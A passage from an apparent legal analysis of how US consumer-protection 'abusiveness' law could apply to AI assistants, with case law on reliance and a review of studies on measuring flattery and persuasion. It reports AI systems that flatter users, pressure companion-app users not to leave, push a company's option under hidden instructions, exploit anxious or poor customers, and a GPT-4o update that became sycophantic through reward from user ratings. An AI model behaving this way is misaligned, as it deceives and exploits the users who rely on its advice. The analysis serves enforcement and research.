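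Mogilnicki is more persuasive about the lack of boundaries. The bureau says that a large or unusual advantage may be evidence of abuse, but that a small or ordinary one may be abusive too. This gives a provider little guidance, and a rule of thumb drawn from the numerical example could be more useful. For instance, a provider could have a duty to rewrite any sales message that loses a substantial share of its buyers once the terms are plain.

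Chopra also asks what material interference adds to deception, since courts try not to read a statute in a way that makes part of it redundant. He answers that deception is mostly about a company's words and abusiveness is mostly about its actions, which makes abusiveness "more of a bright line". That distinction works well for an employee who counts out money on top of a receipt, but badly for an assistant, which acts mainly by producing words. An assistant that answers a question about price with six paragraphs of praise and a figure at the end has obstructed the user and may also have left a false impression. That overlap would help the user in New York, where private individuals can sue only over deception.

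## Testing whether an assistant betrays a user's reliance

A user who asks an assistant for advice usually can't tell whose interests the answer serves. Abusiveness law addresses this through the statute's third circumstance, reasonable reliance on a business to act in the user's interests. Trust in the business's skill is not enough, since a diner can trust a restaurant to cook well without expecting the waiter to advise her against ordering dessert. An enforcer has to show that the user expected loyalty and had good reason to, and that the provider gained improperly from that expectation.

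### How reliance becomes reasonable

The CFPB's withdrawn 2023 statement describes two ways that relying on a company can be reasonable, and allows for others. In the first, the company tells a customer or the public, expressly or by implication, that it will act in customers' best interests, whether in advertising or by "any other means". In the second, the company acts as someone's agent or representative, or helps people choose among the sellers in a market. That role gives people a reason to expect loyalty even if the company hasn't promised anything.

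College Education Services, which sold help with student debt by phone, shows how a company can invite reliance. According to the bureau's 2014 complaint, its telemarketers "created the illusion of expertise and individualized advice" by posing as advisers who could design a plan for each borrower. The company allegedly took fees from people who didn't qualify for its plans and left others with higher monthly payments. An assistant can give the same impression of expert, personal advice even if it wasn't trained to sell, because its replies refer to the user's own debts, dates and worries.

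Enforcers have rarely used this part of the law. Mayer Brown's *CFPB and the Use of Abusiveness* (2021), a law firm's review of the bureau's first ten years, counts three reliance claims among the 23 abusiveness claims brought by March 2016 and three more among the next 21, leaving aside two cases about accounts that banks opened without permission. In most of the early cases, the company had invited reliance through its marketing or dealings with customers, and the product was unlikely to help them. Later, the bureau sometimes seemed to infer reliance from the circumstances.

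### Advisers with hidden loyalties

SettleIt negotiated with creditors on behalf of people who couldn't pay their debts, and charged 25 percent of the debt they enrolled. The complaint in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. SettleIt, Inc* (2021) alleges that SettleIt told customers it would work only in their interests. But the same man owned and controlled both SettleIt and CashCall, a lender to some of those customers, and he had financial ties to another lender, LoanMe. All three companies worked from the same building. Yet SettleIt told the two lenders' borrowers, in its sales script, that it was "not owned or operated by any of your creditors".

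To support its allegation of favouritism, the bureau noted that CashCall and LoanMe held 3.6 percent of the debt that customers had enrolled but received 7.3 percent of customers' payments. A lender that agreed to settlements quickly might also have received more than its share, so the gap justifies a closer look but doesn't prove favouritism on its own. An investigator could make the same comparison for an assistant. If a commercial partner makes 4 percent of the shoes that suit runners' stated needs but gets 8 percent of the recommendations, the provider should have to explain how its assistant chooses.

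SettleIt also told people on its website, "DON'T Borrow More Money". It then marketed loans from the two lenders at 24 percent a year, and customers used part of each loan to pay SettleIt's fee.

Mayer Brown objects that the complaint mentions only a generic promise to serve customers' interests, so it isn't clear what made the customers' reliance reasonable. But according to the complaint, sales staff described SettleIt as the customer's advocate, and a quoted script has the company saying that it sends creditors a power of attorney. A company that negotiates under a client's power of attorney acts as that client's agent, which would satisfy the second route without any promise.

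SettleIt settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The *Stipulated Final Judgement and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2021) required it to refund at least $646,769 in fees and pay a $750,000 penalty. It also barred SettleIt from settling debts owed to the two lenders or to any company that shared its ownership. SettleIt could still offer the lenders' loans if it disclosed the affiliation. The order doesn't explain the difference, but it makes sense, because a customer who knows about the affiliation can turn down a loan but can't easily supervise a negotiation done for her. For assistants, this suggests that disclosure may be enough for a recommendation but not for a purchase that the assistant makes alone.

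In the Access Funding case, the company bought people's future settlement payments for lump sums that typically came to about 30 percent of what the payments were worth. Many of its customers were victims of lead poisoning, some with cognitive impairments. Maryland law allowed people to sell their payments only after they had received independent professional advice, and Access Funding's salespeople regularly suggested Charles Smith, a lawyer and a friend of one of the company's executives.

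The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland wrote in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Access Funding, LLC* (2021) that Smith usually spent five or ten minutes on the phone with each customer. He did not ask for information beyond the sales paperwork or think it was his duty to judge whether a sale was in the customer's best interest. The executive emailed him about what to write in his letters and described him to a colleague as "an extension of our internal team". Four customers whom Smith claimed to have advised either didn't remember speaking to him or said they had never heard of him.

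The court never decided whether Smith had abused the customers' reliance. The bureau generally has no power over lawyers practising law, and the judge found that a jury would have to decide whether Smith had been the customers' lawyer. Oddly, a formal duty of loyalty to them could have exempted him from the bureau's authority. The defendants settled. According to the CFPB's *Access Funding, LLC; Access Holding, LLC; Reliance Funding, LLC; Lee Jundanian*, Smith paid $50,000 and accepted a permanent ban from the industry. The company and its executives may no longer refer customers to a particular person or for-profit firm for advice on these sales.

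A provider could easily recreate this arrangement. Suppose an assistant recommends an extended warranty and suggests that the user get a second opinion from an "independent reviewer" in the same app. If the reviewer is the same model under another name, and the provider earns a commission on the warranty either way, the second opinion gives the user a reason to trust the recommendation but no independent advice.

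### Whether a company owes its customers advice

Navient collected payments on student loans. Borrowers in long-term difficulty could often switch to a plan that tied their payments to their income. The CFPB alleged that Navient instead steered them into forbearance, which pauses payments while interest usually keeps building. According to Mayer Brown, the bureau argued that borrowers' reliance was reasonable because both Navient and the Department of Education had "repeatedly encouraged borrowers to rely on their servicer" when choosing a plan.

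Navient replied that borrowers could not reasonably rely on it to counsel them. Judge Robert Mariani rejected that argument in August 2017 and ruled that Navient had "created a duty to act in accordance" with its own statements, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Navient can’t block US claim it duped student debtors, judge rules*. Navient also could not defend itself by showing that it had complied with education law and its government contract. The duty arose from what Navient said, so the ruling doesn't establish that every loan servicer owes its borrowers advice.

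In a parallel case brought by Illinois, a state court said the core of the claim was that Navient had schemed to push borrowers into forbearance, not just that it had failed to mention the better plans. An assistant that doesn't volunteer a cheaper option is likewise in a safer legal position than one that argues for the expensive option because the provider earns more from it.

Reliance can be reasonable even when the adviser has an obvious interest in the outcome. ITT's financial aid staff worked for a college that wanted its students' tuition money. The CFPB notes that the court still allowed the claim that students had reasonably relied on those staff to act in their interests when signing them up for loans.

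Both rulings came before trial. Navient settled in 2024 for $100 million in redress and a $20 million penalty, and accepted a permanent ban on servicing federal Direct Loans, according to the CFPB's *Navient Corporation, Navient Solutions, Inc., and Pioneer Credit Recovery, Inc*. It had already reached a $1.85 billion settlement with 39 state attorneys general, which covered predatory lending as well as steering.

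### Comparison sites and the 2024 circular

In February 2024 the CFPB applied the role-based route to websites that help people compare credit cards, loans and other financial products. The CFPB said in a circular that the operator of such a site can abuse shoppers' reliance by favouring products because they bring the operator more money. For example, a site might move a card to the top of its list because the issuer pays a higher fee. The circular also covered lead generators, which collect people's details and sell them to lenders.

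The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with its abusiveness statement, so enforcers can no longer cite it as the bureau's current view. New York's attorney general could still apply the circular's reasoning to products outside finance.

This reasoning applies more strongly to an assistant. On a comparison site, a shopper can re-sort the credit cards by interest rate and notice that the top-ranked one is expensive. An assistant may name one card and give sensible reasons for it without showing the user the others, so she depends more on the provider to have chosen fairly.

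### What providers promise and what they take back

A provider that uses a slogan such as "Like an expert in your pocket" promises skill and says little about loyalty, although people generally expect an expert they consult to be on their side. "Meet your thinking partner" comes closer to promising loyalty, but a provider can dismiss both slogans as puffery.

Providers make more specific statements in the rules they publish for their models. Anthropic's constitution says Claude should not flatter users or try to maximise their engagement, and OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to be sycophantic. Few users read these documents, so a provider could argue that nobody relied on them. The CFPB's first route covers statements to the public as well as to individual customers, but an enforcer would still have a better case with a statement the user had seen, such as the assistant's answer when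 she asked whether the provider earned anything from its suggestion.

The terms of service partly withdraw this. In its terms, OpenAI tells users not to treat the assistant's output as a substitute for professional advice. Like the providers' warnings about accuracy, this warning concerns the assistant's competence and does not address its loyalty.

A disclaimer about loyalty could defeat a claim. If a list of hotels begins with "These hotels pay us, and the highest payers come first", no reasonable reader will take the order as impartial advice. The same sentence in the terms of service would be a much weaker defense, especially if the assistant then tells the user that it has picked the best hotel for her. In the TCF ruling, likewise, an accurate written notice did not excuse the rest of the bank's conduct. A provider whose assistant makes the booking also can't easily deny in its terms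 that it is acting for the user.

### Whether warmth and flattery can create reliance

The first route requires a statement like "I only want what's best for you". Praising a user's prose isn't enough, because it doesn't tell her whose interests the assistant's advice will serve. According to Mayer Brown, the bureau alleged in one of the two bank cases that the bank had trained its employees to tell customers it was "acting in your best interest". A companion chatbot trained to sound like a devoted friend may say similar things even if its provider wrote none of them.

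Flattery can also make a person examine a later recommendation less carefully, as a salesman hopes when he compliments a customer before making an offer. But the statute protects only reasonable reliance. Most adults know that charm is part of selling, and a court is unlikely to hold that a friendly manner alone creates a duty of loyalty. Warmth is more useful as supporting evidence when the provider has also made a promise or taken on an adviser's role.

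It seems reasonable for the woman who asked whether to keep her 20-dollar plan to rely on the answer if the assistant normally gives her frank advice about what to buy and she had no warning that this question was an exception. The provider will say that nobody should expect neutral advice from a seller about its own product. That objection is serious, although ITT's staff had a similar conflict of interest and the claim against the college survived.

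An investigator could test whether a provider's interest affects its assistant's advice by describing the same light use of a 20-dollar subscription in hundreds of conversations, changing only the name of the company that sells it. Suppose the assistant recommends cancelling in 80 percent of the conversations about a rival's plan and 20 percent of those about its own provider's plan. The gap would be good evidence that the provider's interest had affected the advice, whether through flattery or some other means.

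The provider might answer that it never intended the gap. The statute doesn't mention intent, but the CFPB defines taking advantage of something as making use of it for one's own benefit. A provider that didn't know about the gap has arguably profited from users' trust without making use of it. That argument fails once the provider finds the gap in its own tests and leaves the assistant unchanged.

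### Advertisements and purchases in a chat

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, starting with American users of the free version and the cheapest paid plan. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence those answers. Anthropic said the following month that it would keep Claude free of ads because it wanted the assistant to act in users' interests.

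A labelled advertisement below an honest answer doesn't exploit the user's reliance, since the user can see that a company paid for it. But OpenAI's promise that advertisers won't affect its answers gives users a specific reason to trust those answers. If a provider makes that promise and breaks it, an enforcer has a strong reliance claim and a straightforward deception claim.

An advertiser could also influence where a conversation goes without changing any answer. Suppose a man who sleeps badly asks for help, and the assistant gives him good advice and then asks whether he would like help choosing a mattress. The advertiser has influenced the conversation if the provider trained the assistant to ask such questions because they lead to advertisements. An enforcer would have to show that the man relied on the assistant to choose what they discussed next. That would be difficult unless the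 provider had promised to keep advertisers out of the conversation altogether.

Purchases create a more direct conflict. When OpenAI introduced buying inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay a fee on each sale and that the fee would not influence product results. It also said that when several merchants sold the same product, their ranking would depend partly on whether they offered OpenAI's checkout. A quick checkout is convenient for shoppers, but OpenAI also earned its fee when they used it. To separate the two motives, an investigator could ask whether the provider would rank merchants the same way if it earned nothing from the sale.

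### How reliance differs from fiduciary duty

Lawyers and trustees owe a fiduciary duty to the people they serve. They must put those people's interests ahead of their own, and they generally can't keep a profit from their position without informed consent. Abusiveness law is less strict and allows a company to earn money from customers who rely on it, as long as its gain isn't unreasonable.

Suppose a man tells his assistant to book a hotel near the hospital where his mother is having surgery. Two hotels are equally close and good. One costs 160 dollars and pays the assistant's provider a 5 percent commission, or 8 dollars. The other costs 180 dollars and pays 15 percent, or 27 dollars. The table compares the likely results if the provider were subject to each duty.

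| What the assistant does | Abusiveness through reliance | Fiduciary duty of loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Books the $180 hotel for the larger commission and doesn't tell him | Probably a violation | Breach |
| Books the $160 hotel and doesn't mention the $8 commission | Probably no violation | Breach, unless he agreed to the commission |
| Shows him both hotels and both commissions, and he picks the $180 one | Probably no violation | Probably no breach, because he gave informed consent |
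| Books the $180 hotel because it misread the cheaper price | Probably no violation, unless the provider knowingly profits from such errors | No breach of loyalty, though perhaps of the separate duty of care |

In the second row, the man got the hotel that a loyal agent would have chosen, so the provider's 8 dollars cost him nothing, but a fiduciary would still have to tell him about the money. That stricter rule is easier to apply because nobody has to decide how much gain is too much. But it would burden free assistants funded by commissions, which would need users' informed consent to each arrangement.

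To enforce a fiduciary duty, enforcers would first have to persuade a court that the provider was a fiduciary, which the provider would almost certainly deny in its terms of service. Under New York's abusiveness ban, the attorney general can skip that step and ask whether the particular user's reliance was reasonable.

### How well the reliance test fits assistants

The reasonable reliance test fits advice and delegated purchases better than the other tests. In the hotel example, a deception claim would depend on what the assistant said or implied about its choice, and an unfairness claim would have to show that a 20 dollar overcharge was a substantial injury. A reliance claim would depend directly on whether the provider used the man's trust to earn an extra 19 dollars.

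Mayer Brown doubts that abusiveness adds much, and notes that the bureau could have charged SettleIt with deception for hiding its ties to lenders. Most hidden commissions could also be charged as deception. Reliance adds more where disclosure doesn't solve the problem, as when SettleIt had to stop negotiating with its affiliates. It also helps where the advice makes no clear factual claim, as in the flattering reply to the subscriber.

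The reliance test does not cover every kind of influence. The CFPB describes reliance as a person's expectation that a company will make a decision for them or advise them on one. A companion chatbot that begs a lonely man to stay for another hour isn't advising him on anything, however much he trusts it. An enforcer would have to argue instead that he couldn't protect his own interests.

It may also discourage good promises. A provider that publicly commits to candid advice gives users a reason to rely on it, which makes the provider easier to sue under the first route than a competitor that promises nothing. The role-based route reduces this problem, because a provider that makes no promises still takes on an agent's role when its assistant shops for someone. Representative Barr's bill would weaken that protection in federal law by counting only reliance that the company invited.

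New York's attorney general would do better to start with a hidden commission on a purchase the assistant made for the user than with flattering advice about a subscription. The user's reliance is easy to explain when the assistant does the buying, and the provider's payment records would show what the provider gained.

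## Measuring flattery, persuasion and emotional pressure

Unlike income from a hidden commission, the effect of a compliment on a customer's decision doesn't appear in a provider's payment records. An investigator who suspects flattery, persuasion or emotional pressure therefore has to measure how the assistant behaves and how users respond. Researchers have published many such measurements since 2025, but few were designed to answer a legal question, so the investigator has to work out which part of a case each one supports.

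| What to measure | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|
| How often the assistant does it | The conduct is a practice that affects the public, and small losses add up to a substantial injury |
| Whether it changes what users believe or do | A message is likely to mislead on a point that matters, or the conduct causes an injury |
| Whether users would object if they knew | Users did not understand what was happening, could not reasonably avoid it, or expected impartial advice |
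| Who gains, and how much | The provider took an unreasonable advantage |

Not every claim needs all four. Proof that users were actually misled, for example, is optional in a deception case but makes it much stronger.

### How often assistants flatter and pressure users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 language models with human answers. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the posters 51 percent of the time.

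A provider's lawyer would find weaknesses in both figures. The comparison with human advice counts only replies that clearly approved or disapproved of the user's conduct, which left a median of 885 out of 3,027 replies per model on general advice questions. For the Reddit posts, the models had to give a verdict with no explanation, according to the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). A model that has to pick one of two verdicts may clear a person whom it would gently criticise in a full reply. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, mostly on models that providers have since replaced.

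*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 even older models with 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of manipulative or harmful reply. On average, 48 percent of the replies contained the behaviour the prompt was meant to provoke. The models tried to foster a sense of friendship in 77 percent of the relevant tests and favoured their own maker's products in 29 percent, but were sycophantic in only 13 percent. That last figure looks low beside the 51 percent from the Reddit posts because Kran and colleagues looked for dishonesty that reinforces a user's beliefs, while Cheng and colleagues counted approval of a user's conduct. An expert witness who quotes a "sycophancy rate" should say what it counts.

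*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 current models as customer service assistants for fictional companies. In one scenario, an airline passenger asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The researchers first recorded which option each model recommended when it had no sales goal. They then added an instruction, hidden from the customer, to promote the other option.

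The nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, pushed the company's option in 13.9 percent of replies without the instruction and 54.1 percent with it. Google's Gemini models followed the instruction in 86.5 to 91.4 percent of replies. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol followed it in at most 2.1 percent of replies, even when the researchers called the goal company policy or offered points for success. A provider whose assistant obeys such instructions would struggle to argue that the behaviour is unavoidable, because a competitor's model almost never does it.

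Jiang and colleagues also wrote each customer's message in two versions that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and a statement that money was not an issue. They counted replies that used the customer's situation as a reason to take the company's option. In the open-weight models, the sales instruction raised this rate by 10.4 percentage points more for customers with money troubles than for those without, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for those who were not anxious. It raised the rate no more for customers who had nobody to talk to, and slightly less for those who said they understood little. An enforcer could use the same method to show that an assistant exploits people who have trouble protecting their own interests.

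*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested sycophancy in longer conversations by having a simulated user press an assistant for agreement over five messages. It scored whether the assistant gave in separately from whether it acknowledged the user's feelings. This distinction is useful in law because sympathy is not misconduct, and an enforcer who treats all kindness as flattery will lose credibility. The eight widely used models tested either gave in under sustained pressure or became cold when told to put accuracy first.

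These scenarios are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often users encounter flattery. The researchers wrote two versions of each scenario. If a trial model failed only one, they kept the version it failed, which made the test harder than ordinary conversation.

Newer models are not always less sycophantic. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored replies from three generations of Gemini on a five-point scale for sycophancy. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.43 and the much more capable Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 1.42, but the generation in between did markedly worse. An investigator therefore has to test the version the complaining users used.

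In companion apps, a more obvious moment to look for emotional pressure is when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) held 200 short conversations with chatbots on each of six apps, with GPT-4o playing the user, and ended each one by saying goodbye. Two of the researchers then checked each reply to the goodbye for emotional manipulation, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?"), a teasing hint of something the user would miss, or role-played physical restraint.

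| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4 percent. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can let people leave without pressuring them to stay. The manipulative replies came after only four exchanges, so they do not depend on a long relationship with the user.

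But De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye in only 11.5 to 23.2 percent of conversations in three other sets of chat records. If users of the five apps behave similarly, the apps would respond manipulatively to a goodbye in roughly 4 to 9 percent of all conversations. An investigator could replace that estimate with a measured figure by randomly sampling the provider's stored chats.

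### Whether it changes what people believe or do

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their life with a chatbot. The researchers told one version to treat the participant's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the experiments based on imagined conflicts, participants wrote a letter to the other person. Half of those who had read the flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read the critical one.

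The experiments compared an adviser who always took the user's side with one who always took the other side, and had no neutral version. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from the second adviser's criticism rather than the first adviser's flattery. The experiments also don't show how the flattered participants would have felt if they had asked nobody.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group that received no AI advice, and their results favour the providers. They gave 1,500 participants decisions on matters such as investments, charitable giving and forecasts, and asked for their initial leanings. Some participants then chatted with an ordinary AI model before deciding. The model was clearly sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the participant's initial view than against it. Even so, people who had leaned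 in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no advice. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82 percent had predicted the reverse. The sycophantic advice apparently still contained enough useful information to correct some first impressions.

Users may be better off with the assistant than without it, and a provider accused of flattery will cite this result to argue so. But the challenged practice is the flattery, so the proper comparison is between the flattering assistant and a plainer one. That comparison favors the enforcer, because when Conlon and Schwardmann made the model more sycophantic, its advice did less to pull people away from their first impressions. But their extra-sycophantic version was much more flattering than the models on the market, so the result doesn't show how much an ordinary assistant would improve with less flattery.

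The experiments on goodbyes measured behaviour instead of opinions. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, choose a farewell message and then stay or leave. After a neutral goodbye from the chatbot, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When it wrote "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. A guilt-inducing plea kept people for an average of 42 seconds.

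People kept writing because they were curious or annoyed, not because they enjoyed it, and many seemed to reply out of politeness. In a sample of participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters said again that they wanted to leave. This is good evidence that the chatbot got people to act against their stated goal, which the FTC's 2023 guidance treats as a sign of manipulation. But they lost about a minute and a half at most, so it is weak evidence of substantial injury.

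*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results on persuasion. It compared AI models with human persuaders over nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI models moved people's views on policy questions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. That was 8.2 points more than members of the public and 4.6 more than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

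The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and it did no better than coached debaters once the researchers limited it to human length and speed. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants could barely tell when the AI was making things up. This helps an enforcer explain why a reasonable customer believed a false answer, and it weakens the argument that users can easily judge an assistant's claims for themselves.

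Multiplying these effects by the number of people who use assistants would be a mistake. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, the assistant argued against one group's views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved support for a specific proposal by an estimated 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. One openly persuasive conversation with another group at the end moved it by 21 points.

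The hidden arguments had few chances to work, because the assistant raised the subject in only about 3.4 percent of conversations and 40 percent of the group never saw it mentioned. Even people who received an argument changed their views much less than those who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained case.

A provider accused of slipping a sponsor's name into unrelated chats could fairly cite this experiment. It helps a provider much less when the assistant recommends a shoe to someone who asked which one to buy, because that user raised the subject and is ready to spend money. The same is true when a subscriber asks whether to keep paying.

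An experiment by Sabour and colleagues, which Jiang and colleagues summarise, comes closer to that situation. When AI advisers had a hidden objective, the odds that people would choose the worse option rose five- to eightfold. Personal information may strengthen such effects, but the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study that found messages tailored to a person's psychology significantly more persuasive and another that found only small gains. An enforcer who claims that an assistant exploited a widower's grief would need evidence about that assistant rather than a general claim about personalisation.

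### Why satisfied users prove little

A provider facing a flattery claim will probably answer that its users like the product, and the data will often support that. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality than the critical ones. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Participants in the study by Sabour and colleagues also rated the advisers with hidden objectives as helpful.

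These ratings can't show consent, because people can't consent to something they don't know about. Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". They approved of a judgement they thought was impartial, and nobody asked whether they would approve of an adviser instructed to take their side. A customer who likes a financial adviser because he seems independent hasn't agreed to his secret commissions. The ratings don't rule out harm either, since the people who gave them also became less willing to mend a relationship.

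User satisfaction still counts as a benefit in an unfairness case, but the provider would have a much better argument if users preferred the flattering version even after learning that it flattered them.

Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that a person had written it. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but its flattery affected their judgement just as much. A banner that says "You are talking to an AI" would therefore be a weak defence to a claim about flattery. A more specific notice, such as one saying that the assistant tends to take the user's side, might work better, but the experiment did not test one.

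Users don't always prefer more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated their extra-sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, participants noticed some bias in the covertly persuasive assistant and said they were less willing to keep using it, although they used it about as much as the other groups did. Market pressure may therefore discourage clumsy manipulation.

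An investigator who relies on complaints would probably find crude manipulation but miss subtler tactics that work better. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed people a companion chatbot's replies to a goodbye and asked how likely they were to stop using the app, on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 for a neutral reply and 74 for one in which the chatbot grabbed the user by the arm. The "one more thing" reply, which had kept people talking the longest, averaged 43. Participants rated that reply as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they did not hold it against the company.

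### How approval ratings made GPT-4o more flattering

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the best public record of how a provider can unintentionally train a model to flatter users.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. A model writes several replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which probably rewarded agreement. The company believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

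Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its standard evaluations looked good and a small trial group of users liked the update. None of OpenAI's launch checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's hidden instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said the update had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of such replies could affect many people.

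OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against the company's Model Spec.

This episode would be a weak basis for an abusiveness case. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether the update increased revenue or lengthened conversations, and it acted quickly once it saw the problem. But an investigator looking into a similar release would know to request records such as the weight given to users' ratings in training, the results of the user trial, the testers' comments and the explanation of the decision to launch. If the trial also recorded renewals or time spent, it could show what the provider gained from the more flattering version.

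After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to hold back models with serious behaviour problems even if users liked them. As a result, there should be a clearer record of what the company knew about later releases.

It can be harder to identify who gained when a retailer or airline runs an assistant on another company's model. Jiang and colleagues trained software to detect from conversations alone whether a business had instructed its assistant to push an option. When the business had also told the assistant to hide this goal, the software scored 53 percent on a measure where guessing scores 50. Training on more varied examples raised the score to 84 percent. That may be enough to choose which companies to investigate, but an enforcer should obtain the hidden instructions before accusing one.

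### A test that an investigator could run

Suppose an enforcer suspects that an assistant's flattery keeps people on a $20 monthly plan they hardly use. A useful test would take 8,000 light users who ask the assistant whether to keep paying, and randomly assign 2,000 to each of four groups. The results in this table are invented.

| What the subscriber sees | Renewed | Renewed, then hardly used it for 60 days |
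|---|---|---|
| The current, flattering reply | 60% | 35% |
| A plain reply with the same facts | 50% | 26% |
| The flattering reply, with a notice that the assistant tends to praise users and favour renewal | 51% | 27% |
| No advice, only the price and a record of past use | 49% | 26% |

The renewal rate is 10 percentage points higher with flattering replies than with plain ones, with a margin of error of about 3 points. For every 100,000 subscribers like these, the flattery would bring in 10,000 extra renewals, worth $200,000 a month. This figure would support a claim that the provider took an advantage, and it would quantify the customers' loss.

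The investigator can address the problem with satisfaction data by looking at the group that saw the notice. Its renewal rate fell almost to that of the plain group, which suggests that people would have discounted the praise if they had known about it. If 60 percent had still renewed, the provider could argue that informed customers welcome the praise. The investigator would then have to check whether those customers had read the notice, for example by asking them afterwards what it said. As in the upgrade example, a harmless notice of the same length would help rule out other explanations.

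The 60-day measurement shows whether people used what they paid for. In this example, 9 of the 10 extra percentage points come from people who renewed and then hardly used the plan. The percentages must cover everyone assigned to a group, not just those who renewed. Flattery changes who renews, so looking only at renewers would mean comparing two different kinds of customers.

Measuring again after a delay also shows whether a change of mind lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. With subscriptions, however, even a brief effect may be enough to cause a lasting loss, because a single decision can lead to months of charges.

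The provider can best run such a test because it can vary the replies that real customers see, and many providers already run such trials. An outside investigator could recruit paying users and record their conversations, but couldn't change the assistant's replies without the provider's help. Velez and colleagues solved that problem by building their own platform. Results from a separate platform can show what a technique does, but they don't prove that a particular company's assistant uses it.

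### Errors that would weaken the evidence

Most of these studies use one AI model to grade another because people can't read hundreds of thousands of replies. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) used two AI graders to score 5,000 replies for sycophancy. Their scores were closely correlated (0.95), but each grader identified the type of sycophancy correctly only about 58 percent of the time. Agreement between graders doesn't guarantee that either is right. The type of sycophancy matters in law because false agreement about a fact may be deceptive, whereas exaggerated praise may be mere opinion.

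Graders also have trouble separating exploitation from ordinary selling. In a study by Jiang and colleagues, AI graders without special training averaged at most 62 percent accuracy, compared with 79 percent for software trained on the task. The two human annotators also agreed less often about whether a reply exploited a customer's situation than about whether it pushed an option. A grader may also favour its own maker. Kran and colleagues noticed that when other Google models promoted Google's products, Google's grader judged them less harshly than other companies' graders did.

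AI grading is still useful for finding suspicious replies, but an enforcer should have people check a random sample, including replies that the grader passed. The checkers should not know which version of the assistant wrote each reply, and the enforcer should report how often they disagreed. The question they answer must also fit the claim. Keough found that a simple verdict on whether a model refused a request explained only 29 percent of the variation in its sycophancy scores. A provider's record of passing ordinary safety tests is therefore weak evidence of whether its assistant flatters users.

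If flattery changes nothing for 90 percent of users but strongly affects the rest, the average effect may look trivial. Deception law can protect a misled minority of that size, so an investigator should look separately at groups such as people in debt or those who have told the assistant that they are lonely. It is best to choose the groups before seeing the results, because checking 20 groups at the usual 5 percent significance threshold would be expected to turn up about one effect by chance.

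## Bringing a claim against a chatbot company

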